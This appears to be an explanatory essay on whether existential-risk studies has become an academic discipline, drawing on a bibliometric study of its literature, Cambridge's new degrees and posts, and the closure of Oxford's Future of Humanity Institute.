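It is not clear whether anyone still maintains TERRA. CSER says on the project's undated home page, *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, that it continues to add publications, but the concept map there uses data from March 2020. The latest list in CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* is for January 2021. The lists for that month and the three before it contain 34 publications, a rate of about a hundred a year. Volunteers could still label papers in 2023, when Jehn used TERRA's data in *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic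 articles* and encouraged readers to help improve them.

### How bibliographic coupling works

Florian Jehn then led a larger study with eight co-authors, including Lalitha Sundaram of CSER and Luke Kemp, who used to work there. On 3 July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", and found 3,437 documents. They used bibliographic coupling, rather than people's judgement, to decide which documents belonged together. This method treats two documents as similar if they cite many of the same works.

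Suppose that one paper has 40 references, another has 50, and nine appear in both lists. A simple count would give the pair a score of nine. Jehn and colleagues gave less weight to references that many documents in the dataset cite:

link strength = the sum, over all shared references, of 1 ÷ (number of times the dataset cites that reference)

If six of the nine are famous works cited 100 times each in the dataset, they add 6 × 1/100, or 0.06. If the other three are specialised studies cited four times each, they add 3 × 1/4, or 0.75. The link strength is then 0.81, nearly all of it from the three specialised studies. On this measure, relying on the same obscure crop experiments therefore links two authors much more strongly than quoting Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

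A program called VOSviewer then grouped the documents that had strong links with one another. The team excluded about half of the original documents because they had no connection to the main group, and also removed very small clusters and documents with only weak links. After reading the titles and abstracts, they dropped eight clusters that most of them considered irrelevant, such as papers about the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient, and later three more that contained very few relevant papers. This left 1,105 documents, about a third of the original number.

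These choices affect what one can conclude. Jehn and colleagues report that every cluster shares at least some references with every other, but they had already removed the documents that shared none with the main group. The existence of clusters is also unsurprising, because the program was designed to find them. The more informative results are which papers it grouped together and which clusters have the strongest links.

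In a report published by the journal, one anonymous referee of Jehn and colleagues' paper noted that the labelling of papers and clusters relied heavily on subjective judgement, so another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results. The referee still considered the methods solid and thought they justified calling the subject a "subfield".

### Ten clusters

The number of documents published each year grew from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, an average increase of roughly 23% a year. It fell in 2020, perhaps because researchers put other work aside to study COVID-19, although papers on pandemics increased. The totals include some papers that mention existential risk only in passing, so they are better evidence that more people use the vocabulary than that more people specialise in the subject.

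Jehn and colleagues named each of the ten clusters. The last column of the table shows whether the papers in each cluster mostly share a hazard or a problem that arises with several hazards.

| Cluster | Typical subjects | What the papers share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, classifications, estimates of probability, duties to future people | A common problem |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of control, military uses, near-term harms, the moral status of digital minds | A hazard |
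| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, the dangers of cooling the planet artificially | A hazard |
| Governance | International institutions, innovation and, above all, geoengineering | A common problem |
| Pandemics | Past epidemics, COVID-19, how the public perceives risk | A hazard |
| Transhumanism | Whether altering human biology would make catastrophes more or less likely | Neither |
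| Global resilience and food security | How to feed people after a nuclear war, a huge eruption or the loss of electricity | A common problem |
| Risk management and mitigation | How one disaster leads to another, and lessons from past disasters | A common problem |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people think about rare events | A common problem |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Engineered organisms, artificial life | A hazard |

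Only four of the ten clusters cover a single hazard, but they include the two largest: artificial intelligence, which accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change, which is close behind. CSER's organisers have likewise alternated between dividing the subject by hazard and dividing it in other ways.

The strongest links connect Foundations, the cluster of works that define the subject, with the clusters on artificial intelligence and climate change. The food security cluster also shares many references with Foundations. The other clusters, such as pandemics and governance, each have more in common with another part of the literature than with Foundations. Climate change has the most even links with all the other clusters.

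A strong link does not necessarily mean that people share a concept. Only two papers in the climate cluster discuss what would count as an existential risk from climate change. One includes threats to the survival and basic needs of a single person or community. The other uses temperature alone and classifies warming of more than 5°C as "beyond catastrophic". Neither definition is close to Bostrom's. Most of the pandemic papers use "existential risk" simply to mean something very dangerous.

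The special issue of *Futures* that followed the first Cambridge conference brought together papers that drew on different literatures. Jehn and colleagues' analysis places four of them in four different clusters. Avin and colleagues' classification is in Foundations, Kareiva and Carranza's paper is in climate change, Halstead's is in governance, and the criticism by Aicardi and colleagues is in reasoning and risk.

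Food security is the best example of a specialism that grew out of the field. It began with two papers in 2015. In one, David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce compared the cost-effectiveness of foods that people could produce after a catastrophe. In the other, Seth Baum and colleagues set out ways to make the food system more resilient. Most later papers build on one or both. The specialists have created technical terms, including "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario" for any event that dims the sun and cools the Earth, such as a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. On Krishnan's test, this small group has its own object of study, specialist knowledge and terminology, partly because its members can work out what people would eat without first agreeing on the value of the far future.

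### Who writes the papers

Baum and Denkenberger have published the most documents in the dataset. Many of the other prolific authors also work on food security. Small groups write most of the papers in the food security and Foundations clusters, but not in the other clusters. So in most of the literature, an author is more likely to be a specialist who occasionally writes about existential risk than someone who makes a career of it.

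Many of the most prolific authors work or have worked at ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, CSER or the Future of Humanity Institute, which has closed. Authors in the United States and Britain account for about 60% of publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute a substantial number, but few authors work outside the richer countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. This concentration makes it harder to start in Nairobi than in Cambridge or London, where colleagues are easier to find.

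About 75% of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific are women. The share of men is about 85% in food security, and only pandemics and biotechnology have close to equal numbers of men and women. Jehn and colleagues used a program that guesses gender from first names, which will misclassify some people and cannot identify anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Such errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

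In an earlier count from TERRA, Jehn had found one woman among the 25 authors with the most papers. Some readers of Jehn's post objected that paper counts are a poor measure of the value of anyone's work. TERRA had also recorded only one paper by Jess Whittlestone, whose AI research mostly didn't match its search terms. Another reader counted CSER's researchers instead, and women were still a minority, at five of the 28 there at the time, or 15 of 44 including former researchers.

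A second referee of the paper by Jehn and colleagues thought influence mattered more than the number of papers a writer had produced. The final version therefore names the most prominent works by citations and by OpenAlex's relevance score: Bostrom's 2002 paper, Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 edited book, and Ord's *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, has more citations than any of them. By this measure, the subject's best-known writers are still its early longtermists, although the counts include citations by critics.

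### Research the search could not find

Jehn's team missed a paper that Jehn had co-written on whether seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, because the paper used neither of the two terms they searched for. Specialists who have already explained why a catastrophe matters may see no need to do so again in a paper about growing seaweed. A search for the field's terms will therefore favour general writing about the field over specific research. Jehn and colleagues suggest that this is why so many of the documents they found are general discussions.

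The effect is greatest for older subjects. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and most research on it has no bibliographic connection with this literature. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, whose work Jehn and colleagues cite, searched the United Nations digital library for mentions of dangers to human existence and found that 69% concerned nuclear war. Diplomats and existential-risk researchers evidently associate the end of humanity with different dangers, or at least describe it in different words.

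AI research may also be undercounted because researchers post much of the technical work on making advanced AI safe to websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which academic catalogues do not cover. AI's true share of the research could therefore be larger than a quarter, but it could also be smaller if people who study AI are more likely than nuclear specialists to use the words "existential risk".

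Errors in the catalogue also mean that some links between the clusters are probably missing. *The Era of Global Risk*, CSER's introductory book, and Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* were among the documents with no connection to the main group. It is hard to believe that either shares no references with the rest of the field. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAlex's reference lists are sometimes incomplete or missing. They read through the unconnected documents to recover the important ones, which they could discuss in their review but could not add to the network.

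The people who decided which papers were relevant all had experience in the field, so they were well qualified to recognise a paper on global catastrophe, but they might have missed the significance of work that used unfamiliar concepts. An outside team of disaster specialists might have chosen different papers. By August 2026 Jehn and colleagues' paper had only four citations in Scopus, so other researchers have had little chance to test its results.

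### Which view fits the evidence

If existential-risk studies were already a discipline, its specialists would probably cite the same theoretical works and publish in the same journals, and many would write papers in several clusters. The evidence for this is weak outside Foundations and food security. Papers in *Futures* are common only in the Foundations cluster, and papers in *AI & Society* only in the clusters on artificial intelligence and on reasoning and risk. However, the formula for link strength makes a discipline harder to detect. Economists all know supply and demand, for example, but citing the same famous textbook would add almost nothing to the link between two of their papers.

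If concern for the long-term future guides the field, most of its work should address the dangers that longtermists consider most important. The large share of papers on AI fits this prediction, as does the prominence of Bostrom and Ord. The transhumanist cluster is also consistent with the values of the early researchers. Climate change fits much less well, because it has nearly as many papers as AI even though many longtermists think an additional researcher would achieve more elsewhere.

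The reason for AI's prominence is also in some doubt. In the draft the referees read, Jehn and colleagues attributed it to the field's origins. The second referee replied that Bostrom's 2002 paper had only one paragraph on AI, and the 2008 book only one chapter, and thought researchers had turned to AI later, after studying the dangers more closely. In the published version, Jehn and colleagues accept that Bostrom's paper mentioned AI only in passing, but maintain that much early work under the new name gave it major attention. If the referee is right, AI's share may reflect what researchers learned as well as the values they started with.

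The clusters do not match the three waves that Beard and Torres described. The Foundations cluster contains Bostrom's early papers alongside Baum and Handoh's work on planetary boundaries and the classification by Avin and colleagues, both from the third wave. This partly supports Beard and Torres's claim that the waves are not rival schools. But critics have to cite the people they criticise, so shared references do not rule out considerable hostility.

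Most of the literature is best described as a meeting place for specialists. Those who work on climate, disease and biotechnology rely largely on their own sources, and their links to the works that define existential risk are uneven. However, small groups who keep writing about definitions, probabilities and food after a catastrophe do form a field in the ordinary sense, with a much larger number of occasional contributors around them.

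Without a comparison, it is harder to judge how closely those contributors are connected. The first referee suggested discussing other subfields that had grown into established disciplines. Jehn and colleagues responded with lessons from climate science and disaster research, but did not measure how much the papers in those subjects share references. Psychology would probably also divide into clusters under the same method, with research on memory in one and on prejudice in another, yet universities treat it as a single discipline.

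## Whether the field can train and employ its own scholars

Psychology remains one discipline, no matter how its literature divides, because universities teach it and hire people with degrees in it. Existential-risk studies could become a discipline in the same way. By Turner's definition, people with a degree in the subject would need to hold posts that let them award the same degree to others. The University of Cambridge now offers a master's degree and a doctorate in the subject and has created several teaching posts, but these are too recent for anyone to have earned one of the degrees and then taken a post awarding it.

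### The Cambridge master's degree

CSER runs the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a taught master's degree that takes nine months full-time or 21 months part-time. The university approved the degree in July 2024 on the recommendation of the Faculty of Philosophy's degree committee, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Regulations for Examinations* (2024). The university planned to admit the first students in October 2025.

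The University of Cambridge asks for a good upper-second-class degree, or its foreign equivalent, in any subject. Applicants also submit a statement of interest, a research proposal of up to 500 words and two short pieces of writing. Ideally the pieces are about global risk, but the university accepts any topic because many applicants have written nothing on global risk. This flexibility is sensible when so few undergraduates can study the subject, but it means lecturers can't assume any shared background, as they could in a master's degree in physics.

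According to the University of Cambridge, students attend at least 48 hours of seminars. Half of that time is for two core modules, on the "Fundamentals" and "Frontiers" of global risk and resilience, and half is for four electives, which change from year to year with staff research interests. Students also take an eight-hour module on futures methods and have ten hours of individual supervision.

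A dissertation of up to 12,000 words carries half the marks, and two essays of up to 5,000 words carry 20% each. A shorter essay on futures methods and a presentation of work in progress carry 5% each. All students share 32 hours of teaching, but most of their marks depend on the longer pieces of work, whose topics can differ so widely that one student could graduate as something of an expert on nuclear command and another on crop failure. By Krishnan's test, a discipline needs its own specialist knowledge and methods, and this degree gives its students fairly little of either in common.

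The University of Cambridge says the course should give students a rigorous understanding of the field, teach them to apply research to unprecedented risks and show them how policymaking works in practice. It also wants them to recognise "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices", a useful aim in a subject where Beard, Rowe and Fox found that people often relied on badly derived probabilities.

The course is still open, and the university is taking applications for October 2027 until 8 December 2026. An earlier university notice that the course was no longer accepting applications referred to entry in October 2025, for which the deadline was 30 April 2025.

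### From "existential risk studies" to "global risk studies"

CSER originally gave the core modules different names. In its *Course Content*, the first was "A Transdisciplinary Introduction to Existential Risk Studies" and the second surveyed what causes global risks, what makes them worse and why they are hard to reduce. When the university advertised in 2024 for two people to lead the MPhil, it called the degree the "world's first full-time postgraduate course in Existential Risk Studies".

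The university now calls the field "global risk studies", although students still learn about existential risk. Its course descriptions give no reason for the change. The older name is still used in some places, including *Global Risk and Resilience*, a listing on the British careers website Prospects.

The content has also changed a little. The course now has more room for specialisation than it did at first, when CSER required only two electives. CSER had also wanted students to examine the field's historical and sociological development, but the university no longer lists this among the learning outcomes. Lecturers may well still teach it. But students usually learn what their discipline is partly from its history, and few other courses would teach them the history of this field.

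### A doctorate from 2027

The PhD in Global Risk and Resilience takes three or four years full-time, or up to seven part-time. Students write a thesis of up to 80,000 words and must pass a review at the end of the first year, for which they submit a plan and 10,000 words of written work. The University of Cambridge expects them to attend CSER's weekly seminars and to present their research every year at one of the centre's events, such as a seminar or the Cambridge conference. A full-time student would be at Cambridge for one or two of the conferences, which could give the series more of the regular participants it has lacked.

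The degree seems to be new. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, CSER's parent institute, did not list it among its degrees in May 2026, and the earliest start date now offered is October 2027. A full-time student starting then would finish in 2030 or 2031. CSER's researchers can already supervise doctoral students through other departments, and Hammer, an epidemiologist at the centre, supervises two.

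The University of Cambridge says graduates' research should "extend the forefront of the discipline". This is weak evidence that it regards the subject as a discipline, because British universities use much the same phrase for doctorates in general. The university also expects each graduate to have specialist knowledge of a related area such as public health or AI governance, which would help those who look for work in another department.

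### Teachers on fixed-term contracts

In its 2024 job notice, *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2*, the University of Cambridge said the new MPhil would "credential new cohorts of researchers and practitioners". It had to ask applicants for a doctorate "in a relevant field" because nobody held one in existential-risk studies.

Charlotte Hammer became an assistant professor at the centre in January 2025. Hammer did a doctorate in a British research unit for emergency preparedness and then trained as a field epidemiologist in Finland, according to a CSER staff profile, *Charlotte Hammer*. Alexandru Marcoci, the other assistant professor, directs the MPhil and was previously a senior research associate at CSER. The first teachers of any discipline have to train in other ones, so their backgrounds do not count against the field, and it will matter more whether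 their successors have degrees in it.

In December 2025 the university advertised for another assistant professor, at a salary of £47,389 to £59,966. It later extended the deadline from 18 January to 8 February 2026 and planned interviews for late March. It is unclear whom it appointed, if anyone. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* describes the MPhil as "popular", but the university does not seem to have published student numbers. That summer it also sought a teaching associate to lead an elective and supervise students. Its job notice, *Teaching Associate*, lists geography, international relations and philosophy among the disciplines the course draws on.

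All these posts have time-limited funding. The director's post does too, because CSER paid for it with support from the Future of Life Institute. The institute has recommended a $1 million grant to the centre and says CSER could not have recruited a director without its help.

| Post | Initial funding | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Five years from July 2023 | 2028 |
| Two assistant professors | Four years from about January 2025 | 2029 |
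| Another assistant professor | Three years from September 2026 at the latest | 2029 |
| Teaching associate | Three years from November 2026 | 2029 |

The dates for the first two assistant professors assume that Hammer and Marcoci hold the posts the university advertised in 2024. If they do, the money for all five posts will run out before the first students on the new PhD are likely to finish. The university may well renew it, and it describes most of these periods as "in the first instance". But Cambridge has begun with posts that may not outlast their first holders, unlike a professorial chair, which Krishnan considers the usual starting point for a discipline.

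Short contracts have also meant that many researchers pass through the centre. In January 2025 CSER had nine research associates, including senior ones, and listed 29 former members of staff, 20 of whom were still research affiliates. Leaving a job at CSER therefore does not necessarily mean leaving the field.

### The closure of the Oxford institute

The Future of Humanity Institute is the best test so far of how secure such centres are. Oxford opened it in 2005 with three years' funding from a very large gift by the entrepreneur James Martin. It funded doctoral students and ran a programme for research scholars and a summer programme for undergraduates. Its own staff had temporary contracts and no teaching duties. Its founder, Bostrom, wanted to protect them from ordinary academic pressures.

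The Future of Humanity Institute says that from 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Lack of money does not explain this. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19. Donors were willing to expand it, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept. Receiving one small grant had required staff to read and write 308 emails, and they called that amount of work "the Oxford".

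Former staff told Ough that they thought the restrictions were meant to hold back their work, but some also blamed the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there before leading CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021, he wrote a letter criticizing Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford gave Ough only a brief general statement, so most of the evidence comes from the institute's side. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) admits that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

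The institute and the faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom complained that the faculty would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, hire another. He meant this as a criticism, but replacing people who retire is also how a discipline survives. Ancient philosophy keeps its place at Oxford because the faculty expects to need someone to teach it, regardless of who currently works there. The faculty had no such expectation about the study of human extinction.

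A department of existential risk could judge its members by its own standards, which supports the case for a separate discipline. Cambridge has made CSER somewhat harder to close by giving it students to teach and placing it in an interdisciplinary institute. If the university closed the centre, it would have to make arrangements for those students, although it could do so by ending admissions and waiting for the remaining students to graduate.

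After the institute closed, its former staff kept working on the same questions at Oxford and elsewhere. The institute noted that AI companies, government agencies and charities had taken up topics that once had a precarious place in a single philosophy department. According to Ough, Sandberg compared the institute to a greenhouse, where researchers started work on a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible and then moved on to another. A field can grow this way, but young scholars who want to spend a career on one of those topics need an employer that will keep supporting it.

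### Stanford's conferences

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) also runs an annual conference. For the third, in 2023, it invited papers on the past, present and future of the subject. In SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, the historian Dan Zimmer says the organisers wanted contributors from a wider range of disciplines and institutions than such events usually attract.

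A talk by Florian Jehn, who led the study of the field's literature, shows what a general conference can add. Governments want farmers to use less nitrogen fertiliser because the excess damages the environment. But nitrogen left over from earlier years could help survivors grow food after a nuclear war, when factories might be unable to make fertiliser. An ecologist and a nuclear strategist would each probably overlook this conflict. Torres, Sandberg and Elizabeth Seger, later a CSER research affiliate, also contributed to the conference, so some people evidently take part in the field on both sides of the Atlantic.

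The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) published conference proceedings for 2023 and 2024, according to its *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*, and held symposia in 2025 and 2026. It has also offered courses, and it ran summer research fellowships for undergraduates in 2020 and 2021.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative mainly invited experts from the San Francisco Bay Area to the one-day symposium in 2026. Ten of the 16 speakers came from Stanford, counting its Hoover Institution, or the University of California, Berkeley. They included a computer scientist, an environmental engineer and several specialists in nuclear weapons, and the programme listed none of them under a centre for existential risk. Stanford has plenty of people who can speak about catastrophes, but other departments and research centres employ them, as one would expect if the field were a meeting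 place for scholars from other disciplines.

### Courses at other universities

Hin-Yan Liu, who wrote about "boring apocalypses" with Lauta and Maas, coordinated a master's course at Copenhagen in 2023–24 that was open to students of political science, economics, security and several other subjects. In the University of Copenhagen's *Policy and Governance for Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, the teachers describe a "Copenhagen Approach" that gives vulnerability and exposure as much attention as spectacular hazards. Each student had to choose a risk and defend a legal way of reducing it.

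The main textbook was Ord's *The Precipice*, which the teachers considered the state of the art in a "nascent discipline" but intended to treat critically. The choice suggests that lecturers who reject much of the longtermist approach still expect students to know it, as they would in a field with a common literature. But the course had only 28 hours of classes and was worth 7.5 credits, an eighth of a normal year's work. Its students graduated in politics or economics.

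The University of Southampton has a module on how policymakers should prepare for catastrophic risks, which uses behavioural science and simulations. Courses have also been taught outside degrees. In *Catastrophe and Collapse*, a course at Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, students compared past mass extinctions and the fall of societies such as the Maya with unprecedented dangers. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative ran an introductory course in early 2022. The organisers explain in *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* that they avoided presenting it as part of effective altruism because they hoped to reach different people.

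Existential-risk studies can draw on disaster studies for methods, but the two fields also compete. University College London has a research master's degree in risk and disaster reduction, which PreventionWeb's *MRes Risk and Disaster Reduction* describes as training for experts who can analyse complex risks and propose solutions. A government that wanted someone to plan for a failed harvest could reasonably hire a graduate from either field.

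### Journals, societies and jobs

Jehn and colleagues noted that the field still had no journal of its own in 2025. Starting one might not help young researchers at first, because an applicant for a post in a politics department needs publications that political scientists respect, and a new journal would take years to earn that respect.

It is less clear whether the field has a scholarly society. CSER and SERI each organise their own conferences, so either series could end if its host lost interest or funding. A society with members at many universities could move a conference between them, publish a journal and advertise jobs.

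The first full-time MPhil students should have finished in the summer of 2026, and there is little public information about what they did next. The university expects its doctoral graduates to find work in international organisations, charities, governments and consultancies as well as universities. That is plausible, since many speakers at the 2024 Cambridge conference worked outside universities. But for the field to train its next generation of scholars, universities other than Cambridge would have to create posts in the subject and hire people with the new degrees.

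A student who finishes the MPhil and wants an academic career can apply for the new PhD or for a doctorate in one of Cambridge's established faculties. The established faculty is probably safer, because there are few posts in global risk and none of the recent ones are permanent.
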